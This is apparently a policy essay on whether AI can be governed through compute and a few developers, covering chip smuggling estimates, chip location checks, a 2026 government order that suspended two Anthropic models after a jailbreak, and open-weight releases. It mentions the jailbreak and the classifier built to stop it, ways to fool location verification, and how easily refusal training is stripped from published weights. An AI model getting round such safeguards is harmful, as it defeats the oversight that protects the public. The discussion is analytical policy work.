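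It is too early to say how much difference the rule will make. Its effect depends on what exporters know about their customers' customers. The rule governs exports and transfers within foreign countries, so it does not seem to cover chips that never leave the United States. Carnegie thinks Chinese companies probably rent some of those too, but usually prefer to rent chips in other countries because American intelligence agencies have more power to monitor activity on American soil.

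### Estimates of smuggling

Most of what the public knows about smuggling comes from prosecutions and journalists. Federal prosecutors have charged employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers containing Nvidia chips through a front company. In the indictment, they specifically allege that $510 million worth reached China, all in April and May 2025. *5G CATS* (2026), a paper on tracking chips, reports that in October 2026 the authorities arrested the owner of Earthmade Computer, a Californian business, over more than $300 million worth of servers. It adds that investigators worked out the routes in such cases months or years later, from shipping and payment records. Most of these allegations have not yet been proved in court.

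Epoch AI added up the public allegations of chip smuggling and reached almost 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. It then estimated the true total in two ways. One method adjusts the known cases down for chips that may never have arrived and up for cases that nobody noticed. The other multiplies the number of black-market sellers in China by what each sells.

| Method | Median (H100-equivalents) | 90 per cent range |
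|---|---|---|
| Known cases, scaled up | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Sellers × sales | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Combined | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The ranges are wide because the important numbers are guesses. Epoch AI assumes that investigators and journalists detect about a quarter of the smuggling, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, but allows for anything from 10 to 80 per cent. It also assumes that the black market had between 38 and 150 sellers in 2024, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year.

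Two earlier estimates are similar. CNAS (2025) estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. It found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, but called these data patchy and probably unreliable. The newsletter ChinaTalk later estimated a cumulative total of 452,000 H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI borrowed much of the CNAS method for the black market, so the agreement between the estimates is weaker evidence than if they were independent.

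Trade statistics offer a more independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Two countries' figures often disagree for innocent reasons, but a gap of more than $3 billion is hard to explain that way.

Even Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, now accepts that smuggling occurs. He told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He maintained that Nvidia had obeyed the rules and had never sold restricted chips to a customer it believed would divert them.

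Much of the questioning was about Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Bloomberg had reported that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia's inspectors could account for only about 86,000. Huang said Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025 because Megaspeed seemed unwilling to let inspectors look at some of the boxes, but he did not believe it had diverted chips to China. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), the committee's Republican chairman and its senior Democrat both said that national security had suffered. Since the parties agree on this, stricter enforcement seems likely.

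### Checking where the chips are

According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the basic weakness of the controls is that they depend on somebody being able to check where a chip goes after its sale and who uses it, but provide no means of doing so. BIS has a small budget and old technology. The administration has asked Congress for $450 million for the agency in the 2027 financial year, but Avellar and Grunewald (2026) write in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that this would not close the gap. They compare ten checks that could be in use within about a year, and prefer those in which companies or private auditors do most of the work.

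The best known relies on the speed of light. Each advanced chip contains a secret cryptographic key, which lets it prove its identity when it answers a message. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond and the signal has to go both ways, so:

greatest possible distance ≈ 150 km × delay in milliseconds

If a server in Singapore receives a chip's reply 10 milliseconds after contacting it, the chip is at most 1,500 km away. It therefore cannot be in mainland China or on the island of Hainan, which is almost 2,000 km from Singapore. A slow reply is much weaker evidence of a chip's location, because it could be due to an ordinary network delay. This makes it easier to rule out a suspected location with this method than to show that somebody has moved a chip.

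Location verification would be cheap. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of less than $1 million to develop the software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the servers. But it works only after a chip is installed and connected to a network, so it would miss a theft in transit. A capable adversary could also interfere with the timing or take over one of the trusted servers.

Nvidia has developed location-checking software called Fleet Intelligence. Huang told the Senate it was already in use, but Nvidia introduced it as optional, and buyers of smuggled chips will presumably not install it. The Chip Security Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved unanimously in March 2026, would make location checks compulsory for exported AI chips. Checks on new chips would still miss many of those already in China.

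Physical inspection is more reliable but slow and expensive, and a determined company can deceive the inspectors. Prosecutors in the Supermicro case allege that the defendants set up non-working replicas of servers they had already sent to China.

Avellar and Grunewald also suggest that BIS ask owners to send in chips that it picks at random, within a day or two. A small sample would be enough to expose large-scale diversion. If an owner has secretly passed on 10 per cent of its chips and BIS asks for 30, the chance that the owner still has all 30 is 0.9³⁰, or about 4 per cent. The scheme would need a register of who owns each chip, which BIS does not have, and trained staff at American embassies to receive the chips.

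None of these checks shows who is using a chip. A server can be at its declared location in Malaysia and still be training a model for a company in Beijing. To enforce the November rule, BIS will have to rely on cloud companies to identify their customers, and perhaps on auditors to check how much computing power each customer gets. Avellar and Grunewald rate both methods as only moderately effective.

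### How much computing power China has

Epoch AI's figures imply that China had acquired about 1.2 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 through legal imports and its own factories. The median estimate of smuggled chips raises the total to about 1.9 million, nearly 10 per cent of all those sold worldwide. Epoch AI also used customs and production records, and found that about 10 per cent of AI computing power since 2022 had ended up in China and 72 per cent in the United States.

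In December 2025, OpenAI was using almost as much computing power as all of China had. Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, DeepSeek and many others shared China's 1.9 million H100-equivalents, so probably no Chinese developer, even with rented chips, had nearly as much as OpenAI.

The controls do not account for the whole difference, because American companies have also spent far more. Black-market prices are better evidence that the controls have an effect. According to Epoch AI, smuggled servers can cost one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. Chinese buyers would not pay that if they could get enough chips legally or if Huawei's were as good.

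Huawei's data centre at Horinger gives an idea of what Chinese chips can do. Epoch AI estimates that it holds the equivalent of 81,000 H100s. It needs about 2.1 kW per H100 equivalent, while an actual H100 needs about 1.45 kW. If its chips were used as efficiently as those in a well-run H100 cluster, which is a generous assumption, Horinger could repeat the Llama 3.1-405B training run in two weeks and the GPT-6 Astra run in eleven months.

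The gap between Huawei and Nvidia will probably widen. Huawei's main shortage in 2026 is high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI expects Chinese memory production to grow quickly, reducing Nvidia's lead in usable memory from 73 times Huawei's supply in 2026 to about 11 times in 2028. But by then Nvidia's chips should do about nine times as much computing per gigabyte of memory as Huawei's, up from almost three times. Together, these advantages would make Nvidia's output about 99 times Huawei's. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as China made for it in 2028, its output would reach only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

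Quality has been another problem. In 2025 Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* described Huawei's chips as prone to defects and spread thinly among many developers, which made large training runs difficult but not impossible. But Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run some popular models and are beginning to train others. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines.

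People in the Chinese industry disagree about how serious the shortage is. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told an interviewer in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. According to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*, a Huawei executive claimed in 2025 that Chinese chip companies had largely overcome the American restrictions, but Huawei was trying to sell its own chips. eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (January 2026) reported that Chinese technology leaders were playing down the idea that they were about to overtake the United States.

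### How Chinese developers keep up

The best Chinese developers have stayed within months of the leading public models despite having much less computing power.

Part of the explanation is that even a small share of the world's chips is enough for a frontier training run. China's chips, including smuggled ones, could in principle repeat the GPT-6 Astra run almost five times in ten weeks. Followers also need fewer experiments than leaders, and better methods and training on the outputs of stronger models further reduce the computing power they need.

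The controls were also looser than their reputation suggests. DeepSeek trained its model on H800s, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the first version of the rules. These chips matched the H100 at arithmetic but had slower connections between them, which DeepSeek's engineers found ways around. When the company became famous in January 2025, many people concluded that clever engineering had defeated the restrictions, and *Mutually Assured Deregulation* uses it as an example of that. But because DeepSeek still had fast chips, the case is better evidence about a badly drawn limit than about what a strict one would do.

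A shortage of chips is more likely to limit how widely a developer can use a model than whether it can train one. Serving millions of customers, or running thousands of autonomous agents on research, takes a lot of computing power every day. A Chinese company's model may therefore match an American one on a benchmark, but the company may be unable to run nearly as many copies. The export controls have failed if they were meant to deny China any model close to the frontier, but they may be succeeding if the aim was to limit how much work Chinese models can do.

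### Have the controls worked?

Supporters of the controls point to Huawei's small output. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that China's shortage will get worse as its demand for computing grows, and that three million H200s would give it more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. The article's general point that Huawei produces far less than Nvidia holds, but its claim that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would leave it with less than half of Nvidia's looks exaggerated. If Huawei now produces close to 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia, a hundredfold increase would take it well past Nvidia unless Nvidia's output also grew several times over.

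Critics answer that a lead in chips does not decide who leads in AI. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* accepts that controls can buy time but argues that they cannot contain a technology that spreads through published models. It notes that Chinese models made up 41 per cent of downloads on Hugging Face over the past year. Downloads are a poor measure of who has the most capable models, though, because the strongest American developers mostly do not publish their weights. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites a study of thirty semiconductor companies that found no sign that controls had hindered innovation at the affected firms. Innovation is also an indirect measure, since a firm can innovate and still be unable to make enough chips.

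The more serious criticism is that the controls encourage China to build a supply chain that the United States cannot influence. Every ban on Nvidia's chips gives Chinese developers a reason to adapt their software to Huawei's chips, and the Chinese government's restrictions on H20 imports suggest that it now wants them to. If China eventually makes good chips in large numbers, chip production will lose the concentration that makes compute governable. Barnett warns that new chips would be much harder to track if they were made in more places.

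This criticism applies more to chips than to the machines that make them. China was subsidising its chip industry long before 2022, so selling it Nvidia chips might reduce demand for Huawei's but would not make Beijing give up on building its own. Selling it advanced lithography machines would directly help it build a rival supply chain. Even Just Security says controls on chipmaking equipment still impose meaningful costs and delays. A government that wants to keep production concentrated has good reason to keep the equipment controls, whatever it decides about chips.

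Chip controls also make any later attempt at oversight harder. A smuggled chip may lack the record of buyer and destination that a licensed sale leaves, and Barnett lists untracked chips among the ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development. If Epoch AI's median estimate is right, about a third of China's AI computing power is in chips whose owners have reason to hide their origin. The United States and China would have to find those chips before they could rely on any agreement to limit large training runs.

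## Whether a few large developers are easier to govern

A government can make a large AI developer in its own country act within hours, as the US Commerce Department did with its order to Anthropic in June 2026. This is good evidence for premise 4, that governments can make the few holders comply. But the order cut off far more people than it named, and its legal basis was doubtful. In a separate dispute, the Pentagon has failed since February to make Anthropic accept its terms.

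### The order of June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse, was for the general public, while Mythos, which has fewer, went only to a small group of organisations that use it to defend against cyberattacks. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's investors, found a way around some of Fable's safeguards (a jailbreak). The government learned of their report and asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic refused, according to David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI (summarised in Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026).

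The licence order arrived at 5.21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, in a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. It applied even to foreigners in the United States and to Anthropic's foreign employees. The letter threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone that night. Its older models stayed available.

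Officials said the jailbreak put national security at risk. One told reporters that the model had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its defences, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026). Sacks said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique had turned up only a few minor flaws that people already knew about.

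Anthropic later tested other models on the same tasks. Several weaker ones found the same flaws, including Kimi K2.7 from China's Moonshot AI, which no American licence order could have withdrawn. Every model tested could also write the one piece of attack code in Amazon's report. If these results are right, the order kept very little from attackers. But Anthropic wanted the order lifted, so its results need to be read with that interest in mind. Officials who feared a serious jailbreak also had some reason to act before investigating.

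After two weeks of daily talks, Lutnick let a group of "trusted partners" use Mythos again on 26 June. The group included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable's users regained access the next day.

### What each side conceded

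Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks dangerous ones. Anthropic says the classifier stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time, but also blocks more harmless programming requests than before. The company promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable new models and their safeguards, to report serious jailbreaks quickly, and to set aside staff and computing power for joint research. According to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026), Lutnick listed similar commitments, including helping to develop standards for future models and reporting malicious activity.

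The government dropped the licence requirement and accepted that Fable would return with safeguards that somebody will probably get around one day, since Anthropic says nobody can yet make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks. Anthropic had already been letting officials test models before release for nearly two years, so most of its promises extended existing practices. The new classifier was the clearest change to the product. The promises are voluntary, though the company knows it could receive another letter if it breaks them.

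### The disputed legal basis

Lawyers doubt that the Commerce Department had the power to issue the order. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two provisions that Lutnick's letter relied on. The first, a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second, a regulation, allows BIS to tell a particular company it needs a licence if its product might otherwise reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The worry about those services was reasonable because the models are so good at hacking, but the regulation covers a short list of countries, while the order applied to all foreigners.

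It is also unclear whether letting somebody use a model is an export, since the weights stay on the provider's computers. BIS said in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export, and Mayer Brown notes that those opinions were still on the BIS website. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that in 2016 BIS said potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it. The House of Representatives passed its bill on remote access in January 2026, which suggests that members thought BIS needed new powers.

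The government could reply that access to a model gives away some of the technology, because someone who asks the model enough questions can train another model on the answers, a practice called distillation. The government could also rely on the part of export law that covers information needed to develop or use controlled items. Rozenshtein thinks this arguably includes a model's answers if they would help someone carry out a cyberattack. This supports controlling dangerous answers more than it supports banning foreigners from using a model for harmless tasks.

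No court has settled the question. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had been using Fable and sued on 23 June to have the order cancelled. It dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The government could therefore send another such letter, and the company that received it would probably have to obey it before contesting it.

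### Why one letter was enough

The letter worked because Anthropic had kept the weights and its customers had no copies. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose this control when they publish a model's weights. A letter therefore could not have withdrawn an open-weight model in the same way.

Anthropic is also an American company that the government could prosecute, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Bove suggests that open hostility with the administration could have hindered the sale. Export law also made the process quick, since BIS can impose a licence requirement on one company by letter, without the public consultation that a new regulation normally needs.

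None of this depended much on how few developers there are. Had there been fifty, officials would still have needed only one letter, as long as Anthropic was the only company with a model they feared. The small number of developers mattered more for its effect on other companies. On the day that Mythos partly returned, OpenAI released its new model GPT-5.6 only to partners whose names it had shared with the government. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government had asked OpenAI to limit the release. OpenAI called the limited release a short-term step. It had just seen what could happen to a rival that turned down a request, and in an industry with so few leading companies, one example may be enough to influence all of them.

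President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June that set up a voluntary process for testing models before release. Sacks had made sure the order avoided a licensing regime, because he thought one would let the largest developers shape the rules in their favour. Ten days later one developer needed a licence anyway, without the published criteria that a licensing law might have contained. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) questions how voluntary the testing process can be after that.

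### Who lost access, and with how much warning

CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) makes clear that Lutnick's letter restricted foreigners but did not require a general shutdown. In practice, Americans lost the models too, as did the organisations that were using Mythos to find flaws in their own systems. The government therefore weakened some defenders in order to hinder attackers. Rozenshtein points out that barring Anthropic's foreign employees might have kept out some of the researchers who could fix the problem. According to Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026), Dean Ball, who advocates regulating developers rather than models, mocked the administration for wanting to sell advanced chips to China while barring Britain from the best American models.

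A more precise version of the order would have been hard to carry out. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that businesses build models into their sales software, programming tools and automated agents. A foreign employee may therefore use a model without logging in to it, and the developer would have to know the nationality of people it never deals with. Developers could prepare for the next order by checking customers' identities, as banks do, but they would then hold sensitive information about an enormous number of people.

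Anthropic had almost no chance to respond before the order took effect. The letter gave no details of the security concern, and the company says officials described the evidence only verbally. The public could not read the letter until Bloomberg published it on 16 June. Officials published no standard that Fable had to meet before it could return, and they reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities.

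Having few developers makes this sort of treatment easier. A department that supervises thousands of companies has to write general rules, but one that deals with five can bargain with each separately. Bargaining has some advantages when a technology changes every few months and nobody is sure what the rules should be. But a company cannot tell what will provoke the next letter, or whether officials are punishing it for something else. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

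### The request to pause cryptography research

On 3 December 2026, The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes for the US government and protects its secrets, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography. This seems to have been a request rather than an order. The agency also wanted the companies to limit further work to a small team in close contact with it, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026).

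Two days later Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the encryption that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses were no immediate threat to the public and did not affect newer "post-quantum" methods, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods. But they announced no pause, and argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

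Outsiders do not know whether any of the companies stopped work. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported that Google had told officials about similar but lesser progress. The companies had not broken the encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. VandeHei also wrote that the administration had rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, and he compared the agency's reviews to a secret regulatory regime. Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, reported that on 8 December the agency disputed the reports of a request to pause.

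If the request was real, the episode only partly supports premise 4. The government gained from dealing with so few companies. It learned about the weaknesses months before the public did, and it could discuss them with every American developer known to be close to a break. On 2 December the agency told the operators of national security systems to move to post-quantum encryption immediately. Eight technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, urged everybody else to do the same (Ma, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*). The government could warn the companies, and they were willing to keep secrets, but it does not seem to have persuaded them to publicly promise a pause. Because the arrangement is informal, voters and Congress cannot judge whether officials asked for too much or too little.

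### Money and elections

Frontier developers can also organise more easily than the general public. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that a small group with a lot at stake organises more easily than a large group whose members each have a little at stake. When California's legislature passed an AI safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024, OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed it and the governor vetoed it. He might have vetoed it without their opposition, but few industries of a dozen companies can get a governor's attention so easily.

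The industry also prepared to spend heavily on the November 2026 elections. Leading the Future, a campaign group that opposes separate AI rules in each state, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group, Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour stronger safeguards.

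The AI industry's campaign spending does not seem to have achieved much. Democrats won both houses of Congress, and Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) judged that the industry's campaign groups did poorly while groups that favour safety rules did well. But it found little sign that AI had decided many votes outside some local races and ballot measures, so other issues may explain most of those results. It also thought strong AI laws had become much more likely, though President Trump would still have to sign them.

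One election is weak evidence against the theory that rich companies can resist regulation. Campaign donations are public and can embarrass a candidate, but companies can also influence the details of a bill in private meetings with officials who need their technical advice. However, Olson's argument that small groups organise easily holds only if their members want the same thing, and these companies were funding opposite sides.

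The government's need for the companies probably limits its power more than donations do. Officials wanted Mythos used to protect American infrastructure, which is one reason its American partners got it back first. Rozenshtein adds that a long ban could have shaken confidence in the whole American AI industry. As the developer knows, a government can therefore switch off a leading model much more easily for two weeks than for a year.

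### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon wants AI suppliers to let it use their models "for any lawful purpose". Anthropic asked for two exceptions, autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon refused. In February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's models. In early March the Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk". This also prohibited defence contractors from using Anthropic's models in their government work, as Kahn explains, and Anthropic went to court.

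The courts have disagreed so far, partly because the government acted under two different laws. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026), a federal court in California found in August that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for what Anthropic had said. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one, accepting the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Anthropic asked all the appeals court's judges to rehear the case, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026), but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

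The appeals court's reasoning fits poorly with the June order. Commerce could govern the models in June because Anthropic controlled them, but in September the court counted that control against the company as a supplier. If a developer gave up control to satisfy the armed forces, for example by handing over a copy of the weights, it would lose some of its ability to prevent misuse.

The dispute also shows that a government can use its power over a developer to weaken safety as well as to strengthen it. The government pressed for weaker safeguards in the spring and stronger ones in June. It did not win quickly. A company with a private valuation of $965 billion could do without Pentagon contracts and pay for a long court case, which a small supplier probably could not have done. But even a company that large could not ignore an order backed by criminal penalties in the same way.

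### Concentrated power as a danger

Having few developers may be dangerous even if it makes AI easier to govern, because a company whose product the armed forces or the civil service cannot easily replace can limit what an elected government does. Voters cannot remove that company's board as they can a government. Many people would agree with Anthropic's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, but might not want its executives, or those of a rival, to choose the next ones.

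Relying on a few large developers could also give a government too much power. Rulers have usually depended on large numbers of soldiers, police officers and clerks, some of whom may refuse to carry out illegal orders. Autonomous systems that do this work might not refuse, or might refuse only in cases their developer has chosen. If two or three companies supply all the best systems, a president who wants to use them against opponents has to pressure only those companies. A secret process for approving models makes that pressure harder to notice.

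Sastry and colleagues, who favour governing AI through computing power, also warned that controls on compute could concentrate power in the hands of whoever runs them. They recommended excluding small-scale computing from the controls and reviewing them regularly. Courts and a published licensing procedure would also help, because officials would have to give reasons that someone outside the executive could check. These safeguards would slow the government down, however. The June order took effect in hours partly because nobody had to approve it.

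### The developers' own calls for pacing

Some developers have asked governments to slow them down. The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), signed by more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown. White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* reports that other major developers backed the call, while policymakers were divided.

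On 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists them as risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators with the same access as employees, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. The speed limit would make a developer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger new model to help build the next one. Amodei does not support a general pause.

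Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a weaker version. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in its capabilities research, and it has postponed pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, contrasts the 14 days with the much longer wait that Amodei wants the law to require. The difference makes sense if a company fears losing ground to competitors that do not wait.

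The six-week postponement will probably make very little difference. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) that it delays dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, or about 5 to 7 per cent of the six weeks. The estimate comes from a model of AI progress that nobody can test yet, but a small number is plausible because Anthropic's smaller experiments continue during the delay and its competitors can carry on as before.

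According to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", a term for companies shaping their industry's rules to suit themselves. The charge has some merit. Audits and resident evaluators would cost Anthropic a tiny share of its revenue but could be a serious burden for a new company, and a rule that slows everybody equally helps the leader stay ahead. But the speed limit would hold back the leaders most, because they have the best models to use in their research. Whether such rules shut out newcomers depends mainly on which companies they cover.

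SB 27, a bill introduced in California's legislature in early December, would cover only the largest developers: companies that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier research and development in the past year and have trained a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. From April 2027 it would cap the share of computing power they could devote to frontier research, and make them wait before using a new model to automate that research. In *Analyzing SB 27*, written for the AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) write that the bill could meaningfully slow AI development. They support it and have advised one of its sponsors. The group expects much more from a binding rule than from one company's restraint.

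### Why voluntary restraint can fail

Two developers may both want a slower race and still not slow down. Suppose each can either wait or race. The pairs of numbers below show how good each outcome is, first for developer A and then for developer B. The numbers are invented, and only their ranking matters.

| | B waits | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

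If B waits, A gets 3 by waiting and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by waiting and 2 by racing. Racing is better for A either way, and the same is true for B. So they both race and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both waited. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Promising to wait does not solve it, because each developer still gains by breaking its promise.

If the government fines each developer 2 points for racing, A does better by waiting whatever B does. When B waits, A gets 3 by waiting and 2 by racing. When B races, A gets 1 by waiting and 0 by racing. Any fine of more than 1 point would have the same effect. This explains how a company can sincerely ask for a law that would restrict it while refusing to accept the same restriction alone.

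The developers may be in an easier situation than this. Suppose A is so afraid of an accident that racing alone is worth only 2 to it instead of 4. If it expects B to wait, it now prefers to wait too, since 3 is better than 2. But if it expects B to race, it still does better by racing. Two developers with this fear would both wait without the threat of a fine, provided each was confident that the other was waiting. Outside evaluators with the same access as an employee could provide that confidence, but a public promise probably could not.

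An agreement is more likely to hold among a few developers than among many. If each developer has a 90 per cent chance of keeping it, and their decisions are independent, the chance that all keep it is 73 per cent for three developers (0.9³) and 35 per cent for ten (0.9¹⁰). Real decisions would not be independent, because one company's defection gives the others a reason to follow. American companies that agreed among themselves to hold back products might break antitrust law, which is another reason for them to want the government involved.

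Some of the developers who would have to wait are in China and cannot be fined under American law. Sebastian Raschka estimates that Moonshot AI lags by three months, which is about as long as the wait Amodei proposes. American developers would not necessarily lose their whole lead by waiting, because they could still sell the new model and they have stronger unreleased ones. But they would have less reason to fear such a law if China had one too.

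## What changes when model weights are published

No American law could stop a Chinese developer from publishing the weights of a model almost as good as the ones American companies are holding back. Anyone who downloads those weights avoids the cost of training. Publication is therefore the main threat to premise 5, that dangerous capabilities stay with a few holders long enough for governments to use their leverage. Most estimates made in 2026 put the best open-weight models three to ten months behind the best closed ones. That is long enough to repair a lot of software, but passing a law and putting it into effect usually takes longer.

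### From a data centre to a hard drive

Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026. Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) called it the largest open-weight model to date. The launch announcement from Kimi (2026), Moonshot's product brand, gives its size as 2.8 trillion parameters and its number format as MXFP4, which uses 4 bits per parameter. A byte is 8 bits, so the weights take up:

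2.8 × 10¹² parameters × 4 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte = 1.4 × 10¹² bytes, or 1.4 terabytes

MXFP4 also adds an 8-bit scaling factor for every 32 parameters, so the total is about 1.5 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary external hard drive.

Running the model takes more equipment, because the chips have to hold all the weights in fast memory. For each token, Kimi K3 uses only 16 of its 896 "experts", which are groups of weights. This saves a lot of arithmetic, but the next token may need different experts, so the operator has to keep all of them in memory. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights would fill 19 of them. H100s usually come in servers of eight, which makes 24 the practical minimum. Kimi recommends 64 or more chips with fast connections between them, because the model runs more efficiently on them. Buying 64 H100s at their release price would cost about $2.2 million, and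 renting them would cost $128 an hour at the hourly rate of $2 per chip assumed earlier.

Running the largest open-weight models therefore takes more than "a few chips". Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, likewise notes that the most capable ones can need millions of dollars of hardware to run at full capacity. But repeating the GPT-6 Astra training run in ten weeks would take about 390,000 H100s, roughly 6,000 times the 64 needed to run such a model. Sixty-four H100s draw less than 100 kilowatts, far too little for a satellite image to reveal them.

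Some developers of open-weight models also seem to need far fewer chips for training than the leaders do. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which about 2,400 H100s could do in ten weeks. Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on Epoch AI's general index of capability. OpenAI's GPT-5, which came out almost six months earlier, scored 150 and probably took about eleven times as much computation, though Epoch AI labels its estimate for GPT-5 "speculative". Kimi K2.5 is therefore below the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, while GPT-5 is probably above it. A rule based on training compute can miss an open-weight model that is almost as capable as a closed one it covers.

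### What a developer gives up

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that a developer who publishes a model's weights permanently loses the ability to monitor users, strengthen safeguards or withdraw the model. People can copy the weights, share them and run them unmonitored.

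Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, but AISI warns that people who have the weights can often undo this training easily. When AISI tested the hacking ability of recent open-weight models, the models' safeguards barely hindered the tests.

The European Commission's power to have a model withdrawn from the market would therefore do little about copies people had already downloaded. Companies that host the model for customers would probably obey a withdrawal order, but criminals would keep using their private copies.

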